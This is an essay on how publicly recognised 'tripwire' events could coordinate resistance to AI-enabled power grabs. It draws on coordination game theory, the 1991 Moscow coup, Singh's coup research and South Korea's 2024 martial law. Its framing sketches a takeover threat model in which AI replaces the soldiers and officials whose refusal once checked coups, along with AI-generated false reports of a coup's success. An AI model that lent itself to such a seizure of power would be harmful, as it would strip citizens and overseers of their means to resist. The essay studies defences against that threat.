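# Public tripwires against AI-enabled power grabs: which events could trigger collective resistance, and how clear they must be

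## Why people who oppose a power grab may still fail to resist it

In an AI-enabled power grab, a person or small group uses AI to illegitimately seize or entrench control over a state. The group could be army officers, the leaders of a company that builds advanced AI, or a sitting government that intends to stay in power without consent. Past power grabs needed large numbers of soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom could refuse. The worry is that AI could do enough of their work to make refusal matter less.

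People mostly resist power grabs without violence, through protests, strikes, court and legislative action, and refusal to carry out orders. All of these depend on many people taking part. Nearly everyone in a population can oppose a ruler and still do nothing, even if they are neither apathetic nor cowardly. One proposed remedy is a tripwire, an observable event that people agree on in advance as the signal for a collective response. Whether a tripwire could help depends on why people fail to act, which economists, sociologists and political scientists have studied since about 1960.

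### The decision to join

Suppose a ruler has dissolved parliament and a citizen is deciding whether to join a general strike. Joining a strike that succeeds is worth +6 to this citizen. Joining one that fails costs 4 (a lost job, perhaps a prison term), and staying home gives 0. The units are arbitrary. If p is the citizen's estimate of the chance that the strike succeeds, joining is worth on average

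6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4,

so the citizen joins only if p is at least 4/(6 + 4) = 0.4.

The value of p depends mainly on how many others strike, and they are all making the same calculation. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. It has two stable outcomes, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change their choice. If everyone joins, the strike is almost sure to succeed, and anyone who stays home gives up 6. If nobody else joins, a lone striker is almost sure to fail and loses 4. Every citizen would prefer the full strike, but years can pass without one because no single person can bring it about.

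A ruler can deter resistance by raising the chance of success people require before they join, or by lowering p, the chance they expect. Doubling the penalty for failure to 8 raises the required chance from 0.4 to 8/14, or about 0.57, so people with a p of 0.5 stay at home. With the original penalty, a rumour that lowers p from 0.5 to 0.3 also keeps them at home, without changing their opinion of the ruler.

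The example assigns staying home a value of 0 even when the strike succeeds, but in reality people who stayed home get their parliament back too. The economist Mancur Olson built *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) on this point. If one more striker hardly changes the result, the restored parliament gives a person no reason to strike rather than stay home, and the +6 has to come from taking part itself, for example from self-respect or from standing by friends. People who feel little of that will free-ride however clear the signal is, so a tripwire can only help people who would join if they thought enough others would.

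### Focal points and common knowledge

Something has to raise p above 0.4 for many of those people at the same time. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling described how this can happen without a leader or a meeting. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time and could not communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Both choices work only because they stand out and each person expects the other to see that they do. Schelling called such a choice a focal point. Focal points depend on shared background. His respondents lived in New Haven, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central.

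Schelling observed that enemies at war can settle on "no gas" without communicating, while "some gas" leaves open how much, where and on whom. A tripwire set at zero likewise stands out more than one set at some quantity. Schelling also wrote that members of a leaderless crowd need a common signal to act in unison, one that makes each of them confident of not acting alone. An incident such as an arrest or a shooting can serve as that signal.

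An incident can trigger collective resistance only if people know that others have seen it too. Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, will each march only if the other does, and each finds an unsigned leaflet under the door giving the time of the march. Ana doesn't know whether Ben got one. Even if she sees the leaflet on his table, Ben doesn't know that she has seen it, so he may stay home because he fears that she will, and she may stay home because she fears that he will. An announcement from a loudspeaker van in their street would remove these doubts, because each would hear it and know that the other heard it too. The time of the march would then be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

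The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that much public ceremony exists to produce common knowledge, which people have when they all know something and know that the others know it too. Some of his evidence comes from television, where companies whose products people want more when others use them pay more per viewer to advertise on the most popular programmes. Each viewer of those programmes knows that many others are watching. Shoppers risk much less than dissidents do, so this shows only that advertisers will pay extra for an audience with that knowledge. But it suggests why a ruler may tolerate private grumbling and still ban a small gathering in a square.

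### Thresholds and hidden opposition

The strike example assumed that every citizen would join under the same conditions. In practice, some people will march alone and others only in a crowd of thousands. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this variation in 1978. In his model, each person has a participation threshold, which is the number (or share) of others who must already be acting before that person joins. Granovetter imagined a hundred people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, until all hundred are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one broken window. A reporter would describe the first crowd as radical and the second as peaceable with one troublemaker, although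 the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

Ten people are enough to show the effect:

| Town | Thresholds | Final number protesting |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| One person drops from 1 to 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| In addition, the person at 5 rises to 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 |

At first, nobody in the town is willing to protest alone, so no protest starts. If one resident becomes slightly bolder and goes first, everyone else eventually joins. The average threshold, meaning the number of people who must already be protesting before a resident joins, falls only from 4.6 to 4.5, and no opinion survey would detect that change. If there is a gap further along the sequence of thresholds, the protest stops growing halfway.

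A tripwire could make up for the missing first mover. If some event led each resident of the starting town to expect five others in the square, the six residents with thresholds of 5 or less would come out at once. The person with a threshold of 6 would then join them, and the rest would follow. Nobody's threshold would have to change, provided that all the residents formed their expectation from the same event. If each resident expected only one other, the two people with thresholds of 1 would come out, and everyone else would follow in turn. But if one of those two were missing, the other would come out alone and go home.

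People also hide their views, which makes it hard to predict whether others will resist. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for saying what seems safe in public while believing something else. His *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) cites a study in which 18 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while as many as 47 per cent believed that most did. The error can be larger under a dictatorship, because each citizen who feigns loyalty gives the neighbours another reason to do the same. Kuran used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everybody, including the people who made them. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution, and about three quarters said that it had taken them completely by surprise.

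An obvious objection is that the theory can be made to fit any outcome after the fact, by inferring that thresholds were low if crowds came out and high if they did not. Kuran largely accepted this and argued that revolutions of this type will keep surprising people, because nobody can observe the thresholds. Anyone designing a tripwire therefore cannot work out beforehand how strong a signal has to be, and a population that looks docile may be one event away from revolt or nowhere near it.

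### A ruler who harms one group at a time

In these examples, the ruler harms everyone equally, which most rulers are careful to avoid. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) modelled a ruler who can violate the rights of one of two groups of citizens while sparing the other. The violation might be an arrest, a ban or the seizure of property. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, Weingast focused mainly on seizure, and on how a state can bind itself not to confiscate the wealth that its markets create.

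The economists Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, put numbers on a version of Weingast's game. The ruler moves first and violates the rights of both groups, of one, or of neither. The groups, A and B, then decide at the same moment whether to challenge. Challenging has a cost, written here as c, whether or not it works, and the violation fails only if both groups challenge. A violation that succeeds takes 6 from the victim. Half of that goes to waste and 3 reaches the ruler. When A is the only victim, the ruler hands 1 of the 3 to B. Compared with no violation at all, A and B then stand as follows:

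| After a violation against A alone | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither challenges | −6 | +1 |
| Only A challenges | −6 − c | +1 |
| Only B challenges | −6 | 1 − c |
| Both challenge, and the violation fails | −c | −c |

B does better by standing aside whatever A does, by c if A submits and by 1 + c if A fights. A can work this out and knows that fighting alone would only add c to a loss of 6, so A submits too. The ruler keeps 2 after paying B. No one has miscalculated, and B may even dislike what the ruler is doing.

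A violation against both groups at once would bring the ruler 6, but both might challenge it. Each group gains by challenging if it thinks the chance that the other will challenge is above c/6. As in the strike problem, there are two stable outcomes, one where both groups challenge and one where neither does. Singling out A earns the ruler less but is safer. If the parties meet only once and care only about their own payoffs, the game has no stable outcome in which the ruler leaves both groups alone.

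Weingast's solution relies on rulers and citizens meeting repeatedly, so that B may be the next victim. Suppose, for illustration, that c is 1. By defending A now, B loses 2, which is the bribe it gives up plus c for the challenge. If B stands aside, A will not help when B is targeted, and B will lose 6 instead of the 1 it would have lost in a joint challenge. Defending A is therefore worthwhile if B thinks its chance of being targeted later is above two in five.

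A bargain like this requires the two groups to agree on what counts as a violation. They differ in wealth, religion or party, and each has its own idea of where rights end. Weingast argues that such differences are hard to resolve if everyone has to decide alone where the limit is. A constitution, or a pact between the groups' leaders, can set that limit. It works as a focal point because A and B can both look at the same text and expect each other to respond to the same act. Once the ruler expects a joint challenge to any violation, staying within the limit is in the ruler's own interest, and neither group incurs c. Weingast calls such a limit self-enforcing.

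Weingast's historical case is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688–89. The Tories had largely stood by while the Crown moved against the Whigs, and they joined the Whigs only after James II turned on the Tories too. The Declaration of Rights then listed the royal acts that both parties would treat as violations. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, observes that constitutions often form out of crises. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to agree on such limits in advance, because in England the agreement came after both groups had been hurt.

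### What happens when people play the game

Cason and Mui objected to the role of repetition in this argument, because a ruler can also remember who resisted. If B defends A, the ruler can punish B by making B the next victim, and B cannot be sure that A will return the favour. In their 2012 experiment, one subject played the ruler and two played the groups over many rounds. Rulers did target players who had resisted on another's behalf. Repetition reduced divide-and-rule compared with a single round, but rulers still chose it at least half the time. When Cason and Mui reshuffled the labels A and B each round, so that the ruler could not tell who had resisted before, the spared player became significantly more likely to help the victim.

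Talking also helped. When Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, let the two players exchange non-binding messages in a single round, the share of outcomes without any violation rose from 7 per cent to between 25 and 37 per cent, depending on whether the messages came before or after the ruler's move. Messages should not help if players care only about their own payoff, since a spared player loses nothing by promising to fight and then breaking the promise. Some people evidently will give up some of their own payoff to stop an injustice to somebody else, and messages let them find each other. In the later, repeated games, a private yes-or-no statement of intent again cut divide-and-rule substantially. The spared player's statement mattered most, and stated intentions did more to coordinate resistance than the record of who had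 resisted before.

A laboratory finding from 2007 complicates the case for public pledges. When rulers could read the players' messages, players wrote different ones, and the rulers used them to choose their victims. People who want to resist need common knowledge among themselves, but a public declaration that creates it also lets the ruler identify them. Three people in a laboratory differ greatly from a country, where no single bystander is pivotal and the penalties are real. The experiments carry over best to large organised bodies such as unions, parties and churches, whose refusal could decide the outcome and whose leaders can talk in private.

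The bystanders who matter most in a power grab may be officials. Dragu and Polborn (2021) apply similar reasoning to administrators ordered to violate rights. An administrator's choice depends partly on what colleagues will do, and human rights law can coordinate those expectations if its gist is common knowledge. On this argument, publicising the law can affect how far a government complies with it, because each administrator learns what the others consider unacceptable.

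In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) describe a legal order in which ordinary citizens punish wrongdoers by withdrawing cooperation, with no central authority to make them do it. Citizens can sustain this only if they share one scheme for deciding what deserves punishment, and the institution that announces the scheme has to be stable, open, universal and clear. If the rules shift or allow several readings, each citizen starts to doubt that the others will see the same violation. Hadfield and Weingast concede that they do not yet know how to build such an order where none exists.

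### Three uses of the word "tripwire"

In military strategy, a tripwire is a small garrison on an ally's territory. It is too weak to stop an invasion but certain to suffer casualties, which are meant to draw the country that sent it into the war. Schelling described the Western troops in Cold War Berlin this way. In 2021, Dan Reiter and Paul Poast doubted that such forces deter much, since an attacker may overrun them quickly and the government at home may still decide against war.

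AI policy also uses the word "tripwire" for capability thresholds. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky sketched a list of tripwire capabilities, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose tests find such a capability is supposed to have certain protections in place or hold the model back. Specialists interpret the test results, and a single company is responsible for acting on them.

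A public tripwire against a power grab depends on a response from many citizens and officials, none of whom can order the rest to act. Ordinary people must therefore be able to see the event, recognise it as a violation, and expect others to recognise it too. A red line is a publicly stated limit on conduct, with a stated or implied response if someone crosses it. A government or a company can draw one alone, but crossing it becomes a tripwire only when the people who would have to resist expect one another to treat it as the moment to start resisting.

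## Moscow 1991: a coup that failed to look inevitable

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials seized power in Moscow and gave it up three days later. They controlled the army, the KGB (the Soviet security service) and state television, while their main opponent had a parliament building and a crowd. In *Seizing Power*, a study of military coups, Naunihal Singh (2014) argues that a coup's success depends on whether officers come to believe that the plotters will win. On this account, soldiers in a coup face much the same problem as the citizens in the strike example, because each must guess what the others will do.

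### Three days in August

The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, was on holiday in Crimea and due back in Moscow on 20 August to sign a treaty that would transfer much of the central government's power to the republics. Hardliners in his cabinet decided to stop the signing. *The botched coup that presaged the end of the Soviet Union*, a Spectator review of a history by Robert Service, identifies Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, as the ringleader. The defence minister Dmitry Yazov, the interior minister, the prime minister, the vice-president Gennady Yanayev and three less prominent men joined him. On Sunday 18 August they cut the telephone lines to Gorbachev's villa and sent a delegation to demand that he declare a state of emergency or resign. He refused, and KGB guards kept him inside.

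At six on Monday morning, state radio and television announced that Gorbachev was ill, that Yanayev had taken over his duties and that a State Committee on the State of Emergency was running the country. The committee banned strikes and demonstrations, allowed only nine newspapers to publish and promised city dwellers plots of land. About 4,000 soldiers and 350 tanks moved into Moscow. *Televorot* (Bonnell and Freidin, 1993), a study of how television covered the coup, recounts that paratroopers had surrounded the state television building at dawn. Television showed *Swan Lake* while the armour rolled in, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

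The committee had ordered 250,000 pairs of handcuffs, but the KGB arrested almost nobody. Commandos from the KGB's Alpha Group surrounded the country house of Boris Yeltsin, whom Russians had elected president of their republic in June, and then let him leave. By nine o'clock he was in the Russian parliament building, known as the White House. Frontline reported that the committee did not cut the telephone lines either, so Yeltsin could send appeals to the provinces and coordinate the opposition. He called the takeover an unconstitutional coup and asked for a general strike. A decree in his name declared the committee's orders void and its members liable to prosecution. His supporters pasted flyers on poles around the city, and he climbed onto a tank outside the White House to address the crowd.

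That afternoon Yanayev held a press conference on live television. His hands shook, and reporters asked him directly about carrying out a coup. Bonnell and Freidin think the committee may not have known the broadcast was live. The main evening news, *Vremya*, typically drew 150 million viewers, more than 80 per cent of Soviet adults. That night it opened with the committee's decrees. Then, with soldiers in the studios, its editors ran a report by a young journalist, Sergei Medvedev, that showed the barricades and Yeltsin on the tank. The Columbia Journalism Review calls the report the first clear signal that the hardliners might fail.

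On Tuesday the city's military commandant imposed a curfew, and the committee decided to storm the White House that night. Alpha's commander, Viktor Karpukhin, walked among the crowd with other officers to judge whether an assault was possible. He then tried to persuade his superiors to cancel it, arguing that it would end in a bloodbath. An airborne general, Alexander Lebed, secretly told the defenders when to expect the attack. The committee's side immediately denied rumours that Yazov had resigned from the committee because of his health, according to Foye (1991), in *Leading Plotters in the Armed Forces*, a Radio Liberty report written two weeks after the coup.

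At about one o'clock on Wednesday morning, three men died in a clash with armoured vehicles in a tunnel near the parliament, but Alpha never moved. Later that morning the army's high command met under Yazov, asked him to leave the committee and ordered the troops out of Moscow. Yanayev dissolved the committee in the afternoon, and Gorbachev landed in Moscow that night. He returned to office, but Yeltsin got most of the credit and soon held most of the power.

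### Officers who want to be on the winning side

Two accounts of coups do not fit Moscow well. The best-known older one, set out in Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook*, treats coups as battles won by the side with more speed, secrecy and tactical skill. But the committee had far more force than it needed to take one building. The other account treats a coup as a violent election, in which each side tries to persuade officers and politicians that its cause is right. But the committee was not especially unpopular at the start. In a poll of Russians on the Monday morning, about 24 per cent thought it could raise living standards and 42 per cent had no opinion.

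Singh proposes that officers care most about ending up on the same side, even above their politics, because a split army means civil war, with their own soldiers dying for a lost cause. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz points out in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that this would explain why coups usually kill so few people, since officers on the losing side stop fighting once they can see who is winning.

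Singh models the choice with a standard game in which two players want different outcomes but would both rather make the same choice than different ones. Suppose one commander hopes the coup succeeds and another hopes the government survives. Each has to pick a side without knowing what the other will do.

| | Commander who favours the coup | Commander who favours the government |
|---|---|---|
| Both back the coup | 2 | 1 |
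| Both back the government | 1 | 2 |
| They split | 0 | 0 |

If the second commander puts the chance that the first will back the coup at q, backing it too is worth q to him and backing the government is worth 2(1 − q). He will therefore join a coup he dislikes if q is above two thirds. If a split is worth −4 to each commander instead of 0, that threshold falls to 6/11, or about 0.55. For a commander who likes the coup, it rises from one third to 5/11, or about 0.45. So the more the two fear a civil war, the less their opinions of the coup affect their choices. If the same news leads both to the same estimate of the chance that the other will back the coup, they will choose the same side unless that estimate is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

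A plotter's main task, then, is to raise q for everyone at once. Singh calls this "making a fact". In an interview quoted by the Kellogg Institute, he said that a plotter should say "We've already won" rather than ask for the support he needs to win. The claim can work even on an officer who doubts it, because he has reason to fall in line if he thinks his colleagues may believe it or may expect others to believe it.

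The committee in Moscow did a poor job of making its coup look inevitable. It used its airtime to talk about Gorbachev's health and its own programme, and then showed the country a frightened man at a press conference. Meanwhile, Yeltsin's camp widely claimed that officers and soldiers were deserting in large numbers. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, summarises Singh's view that the committee members then became almost sure their troops would disobey and called off the assault at the last moment. Only a few units had actually changed sides by then, among them part of a tank battalion outside the parliament.

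The Moscow Times' *How I Remember the Putsch* (2018), an opinion piece, offers a recollection that fits the theory almost too well. It describes army and Alpha commanders waiting at their bases for the order to attack and seeing on official television that the coup was falling apart. The *Vremya* report may well have shaken them, but it did not end the coup, since the committee decided the following afternoon to storm the building.

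Other testimony counts against Singh's explanation. Yazov's deputy, General Yurii Yashin, said that the high command ordered the withdrawal before it was clear that the coup would fail. If so, the generals were not waiting to see who would win, and some may have thought the coup wrong or not worth the killing. Foye warns that Yashin was trying to deflect blame from the army. After the coup failed, nearly everyone who had held a command that week had a motive to say they had resisted it.

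### 471 attempts, and seven of them in Ghana

Singh bases his case on many coups besides Moscow. He assembled a dataset of every known coup attempt in the world from 1950 to 2000, 471 in all, of which 238 succeeded. He also recorded about 300 hours of interviews with participants, mostly about seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. Most of the officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They said they had tried to back the likely winner, to protect themselves and their men. This is direct evidence for the theory, but an officer with less creditable motives would also tell a researcher that he was protecting his soldiers.

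Coups succeed more often when their leaders hold higher rank. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found a similar pattern in a separate dataset of 477 attempts up to 2017. Officers who belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts, and officers outside it in 29 per cent. Singh argues that a general's claim to speak for the army is easier to believe, and that a general can call the other generals to a meeting. Sutton (2016), in a review of *Seizing Power*, objects that generals may just have more troops. The figures can't separate the two explanations, but colonels and majors, who command the fighting units directly, do worse than generals, who have to act through them, and this somewhat favours Singh's explanation.

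The Ghanaian cases show the mechanism in more detail. By 1978 almost every senior officer in the country wanted to be rid of the military ruler, General Acheampong. They could not safely say so to one another, and a meeting without him would have looked like a plot. Then Acheampong sent a letter criticising the command structure. One general used it as a pretext to call a series of meetings, which ended in a bloodless coup in Acheampong's office. The meetings gave the officers common knowledge of a view they already shared.

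Another of Singh's cases fits his account less well. In 1967 junior plotters took control of the broadcasts, and the confusion kept senior officers from opposing them, but mid-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. Rabinowitz concludes that loyalty mattered more than messaging in this case, and adds that a government's popularity may determine whether a claim of victory sounds plausible.

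Orbach makes the same point with coups that Singh's dataset leaves out. In July 1944, German officers who had tried to kill Hitler kept telling their colleagues that the whole army was with them. Once news spread that he had survived, nobody believed them, because everyone assumed that soldiers would not move against Hitler while he lived. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers held much of the city centre and the army leadership wavered until the emperor ordered the revolt put down. These cases are stronger evidence against Singh's claim that ideology doesn't matter than against the coordination game, because officers used shared beliefs about Hitler and the emperor to predict what the others would do. This is encouraging for tripwires, since it suggests that a public statement from someone all sides recognise can decide the outcome faster than a show of force.

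### Alarms that help the plotters

If officers side with whoever they expect to win, a coup's opponents and its plotters are racing to give the first public account that others will believe. How that account sounds matters a great deal. In one of Singh's cases, Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings, who took power in Ghana in 1979 and again in 1981, succeeded with fewer than a dozen armed men. The government had broadcast warnings about the threat he posed and pleaded with people not to cooperate with him. Soldiers who heard this learned that the government was afraid of Rawlings and thought he might find helpers, and they knew that other soldiers had heard it too. Standing aside was the safe choice, and it became safer as more soldiers did it.

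Yeltsin spoke as the head of a working government and treated the committee as the side in trouble, rather than asking anyone to save him from it. He declared its orders void, threatened its members with prosecution, later took command of the security forces on Russian soil, and offered an amnesty to soldiers who joined him. On Monday morning he had little means of enforcing any of this.

This suggests that an alarm against a power grab should report what has already gone wrong for the plotters, such as which units have refused orders, which court has ruled against them, and which officials are still at their desks. A plea like "Democracy is in danger, please help" leaves people wondering who is winning. The evidence for this is thin, because Ghana's government was weak in other ways and we can't know whether a calmer broadcast would have changed the outcome. Yeltsin's side exaggerated the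 desertions and got away with it, but a body that will need people to believe it again shouldn't do the same, especially if AI-generated reports of a coup's success are also circulating.

The crowd played a smaller part than legend has it, but an important one. *Eternal Russia* (1994), which includes an eyewitness account of the coup, stresses how limited the response was to Yeltsin's call for a general strike. Singh holds that civilians matter only insofar as they influence officers. In The Moscow Times' *The Forgotten Coup*, Gennady Burbulis, one of Yeltsin's closest aides, counted civilian resistance as a crucial factor. Singh and Burbulis can both be right. The people around the White House could not have stopped Alpha, but Karpukhin walked among them and saw that he would have to kill a great many to get inside. By gathering where every commander could see them, they made orders harder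 to obey.

### Would arresting Yeltsin have been enough?

The strongest argument for the battle view, and the obvious reply to Singh, is that the committee should have arrested Yeltsin at his country house. Without him, nobody would have issued the decrees or stood on the tank. The coup's failure would then look more like the result of his lucky escape than of what people expected to happen. An arrest on Monday morning would probably have made the coup much more likely to succeed.

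Arresting Yeltsin would not have guaranteed the coup's success. In Leningrad, the Soviet Union's second city, the mayor, Anatoly Sobchak, denounced the coup on local television, and hundreds of thousands of demonstrators, with police support, kept the army out. Yeltsin's vice-president and the head of the Russian parliament were also free and willing to speak. The arrest of an elected president might have become the signal to resist. If a crowd had gathered, the committee would still have needed commanders willing to fire on it.

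An arrest also required someone to carry it out. Karpukhin later claimed that Kryuchkov had ordered him to seize Yeltsin and that he had disobeyed, though others have questioned his account. If he told the truth, the plan failed because of the doubts about obedience that Singh describes; otherwise, the committee blundered. The main reason to be careful about applying the lesson of 1991 to AI is that a plotter who could send machines in Alpha's place would not have needed Karpukhin to obey.

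### Broadcasting after social media

In 1991 one news programme reached most adults. Plotters today cannot count on silencing everyone else, and Orbach thinks Singh's emphasis on seizing the broadcasting station is a little dated. His example is Turkey in July 2016, where rebel soldiers took over the state broadcaster and announced they were in charge. President Erdoğan answered through a video call on an aide's phone, angry crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup.

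In 2019 the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó posted a video on Twitter at dawn, calling on the army to rise against President Nicolás Maduro. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups*, Singh said that a broadcast creates common knowledge because everyone hears it at the same moment, whereas an officer who sees a tweet doesn't know how many of his colleagues have seen it. He added that few officers would follow Guaidó's account, because military intelligence might notice. Singh told GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó's "Coup" Failed* that a viral tweet reaches perhaps 2 per cent of the population over five days, while coups are over in hours. He also criticised Guaidó for appearing in the video with a few low-ranking soldiers instead of a general.

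Venezuela is an ambiguous test because Maduro survived even though he waited twelve hours to appear on television, a delay that Singh thought made him look weak. Turkey supports Singh more than it first seems to. Erdoğan's call became a national event when a television presenter held the phone up to a studio camera, so Turks still learned through a broadcast what other Turks now knew. The plotters had lost their monopoly on broadcasting. Singh limited the claim about social media to the present, saying that none of it worked like a broadcast "right now". Five years later, when South Korea's president declared martial law, much of the country followed events live on their phones.

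## Seoul 2024: martial law reversed within hours

Late on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on live television. Lawmakers voted to lift it about two and a half hours later, and Yoon gave way before dawn. This was an attempted self-coup, in which a sitting leader illegally seizes extra powers. Unlike the plotters in Moscow, who used a story about Gorbachev's health as cover, Yoon announced what he was doing, and South Korean law already specified who could lift martial law and how.

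### The night of 3 December

Yoon's conservative People Power Party was in the minority in the National Assembly, where opposition parties held 192 of the 300 seats. Yoon began his address at 22:23, accused the opposition of colluding with North Korea and trying to overthrow the democratic order, and declared martial law at 22:27. About an hour later General Park An-su, the army chief and now martial law commander, issued a decree that banned strikes, rallies and all political activity, including Assembly sessions, and put the media under military control.

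The opposition had begun to act before the decree was issued. Assembly Speaker Woo Won-shik called every lawmaker to the building. Lee Jae Myung, leader of the largest opposition party, the Democratic Party, urged citizens to go there too. He started a livestream on his way there at about 22:50 and spoke to some 70,000 viewers. Police had blocked all the entrances by 23:04, so Lee and Woo climbed over the fence. Around 2,000 people gathered outside, and some of them helped lawmakers get past the police.

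Special forces landed by helicopter shortly before midnight. Staff had piled furniture against the doors. Soldiers broke windows and climbed in at 00:36, and staff held them back with fire extinguishers. The session opened at 00:48. At 01:02 all 190 members present voted to lift martial law, 172 from the opposition and 18 from Yoon's party. The troops began to leave within ten minutes. Yoon announced at 04:27 that he would comply, and his cabinet ended martial law three minutes later.

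### Why everyone recognised it

Yoon's live address made his violation common knowledge in under five minutes. Martial law is also a legal status that is either in force or not, so nobody had to judge how far the president had overstepped. Schelling's "no gas" rule is clear for the same reason.

South Koreans also knew what martial law meant. It had last been declared in 1980, when troops killed protesters in Gwangju. DW reported that the armed soldiers at parliament in 2024 reminded many people of the dictatorships of the 1970s and 1980s. Opposition politicians had been predicting a declaration since late summer, though the presidential office called the idea groundless. At his confirmation hearing that September, the incoming defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, said talk of martial law was out of date and asked whether the military would even follow such an order. The warnings persuaded few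 people at the time, but because of them some lawmakers had already thought about how they would respond.

Article 77 of the constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it. Lawmakers therefore knew that they needed 151 votes and where to cast them. The opposition held 192 seats, so it could still have reached a majority if 41 of its members had been arrested, blocked or too frightened to come. Citizens could work out that they needed to help lawmakers get into the building and hold soldiers back. By contrast, when Yeltsin called for a general strike in 1991, people had to guess how many strikers would be enough and how long they would need to stay out.

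A known meeting place also helps those trying to seize power. According to his indictment, Kim Yong-hyun ordered commanders to keep the number of lawmakers in the building below 150. Rulers in Cason and Mui's experiments similarly exploited the players' messages.

Choo Kyung-ho, the floor leader of Yoon's party, called its lawmakers to party headquarters, while the party's leader, Han Dong-hoon, opposed martial law and his faction went to the Assembly. About 90 of the party's 108 lawmakers did not vote. Police kept some lawmakers out, so it is hard to tell how many absences Choo's summons caused, but a few dozen more on the opposition side would have stopped the vote. In September 2026 a special counsel asked a court to jail Choo for 20 years for helping Yoon, according to The Korea Herald's *Special counsel seeks 20-yr prison term for Daegu mayor* (2026).

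The rule alone was not enough, since a South Korean president ignored the Assembly's vote to lift martial law in 1952. ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* attributes the different result in 2024 to the citizens, soldiers, police and officials who accepted the vote.

### What the soldiers did before and after the vote

The Constitutional Court later found that the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. The court did not say which mattered more in its verdict (2025), translated in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*. The timing of events helps in judging this, because only what happened before the vote at 01:02 can have made it possible.

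| Time | Conduct |
|---|---|
| 22:46 to 23:31 | An officer controlling Seoul's airspace keeps the helicopters out |
| 00:43 | A colonel asks his commander to reconsider an order to drag lawmakers out |
| 00:50 to 01:00 | A general passes on a similar order, according to a subordinate |
| **01:02** | **The Assembly votes to lift martial law** |
| 01:06 | Soldiers cut the power to part of the Assembly's basement |
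| 01:11 | Troops begin to withdraw |
| About 01:20 | The colonel tells reinforcements to wait outside |

The delay to the helicopters probably mattered most. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused them entry to the capital's airspace three times, delaying them by 40 minutes. If they had arrived 40 minutes sooner and nothing else had changed, soldiers would have been inside the building by 23:56, more than an hour before the vote. Kim refused because nobody would tell him clearly what the flights were for. He was applying an ordinary rule, and he might have done so without any signal to resist.

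Accounts conflict about what happened at the chamber doors. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon told him by phone to drag out the people inside. Kwak said he thought this was illegal and ordered his men to stay out of the chamber. But one of his brigade commanders testified that Kwak had passed the order on and suggested cutting the electricity if necessary, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*. Soldiers did cut some of the power, but four minutes too late to affect the vote. The Korea Times (2024) reported that Yoon's lawyer denied the president had ever said "arrest them" or "drag them out". Kim Yong-hyun told the Constitutional Court that he had wanted *yowon* (agents) brought out. The word sounds much like *uiwon* (lawmakers).

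The most celebrated refusal came after the vote, when Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command told his troops not to cross Seogang Bridge, which leads to the island where the Assembly stands. The Korean weekly Hankyoreh21's investigation *Colonel Cho Sung-hyun That Day* (2026) sets out the timing from witness statements. Cho received the order to drag lawmakers out at 00:42 and agreed. About a minute later he called back to ask for a review, arguing that his unit could not do it alone. He testified that he never gave that order to the 15 men he already had inside the grounds. He did give them the order that replaced it, to clear a path for the special forces when they brought lawmakers out. Another 50 of his soldiers reached the bridge at 01:04, two minutes after the vote, and their commander recalled Cho telling them at about 01:20 to wait.

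Cho's call to his commander may have gained some time before the vote. His order at the bridge could not have, but it could still have helped to end martial law, because fifty more soldiers in the building might have encouraged Yoon to persist. An officer testified that Yoon told the Capital Defense Command to keep trying even if the motion passed, and said he could declare martial law two or three more times, according to Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*.

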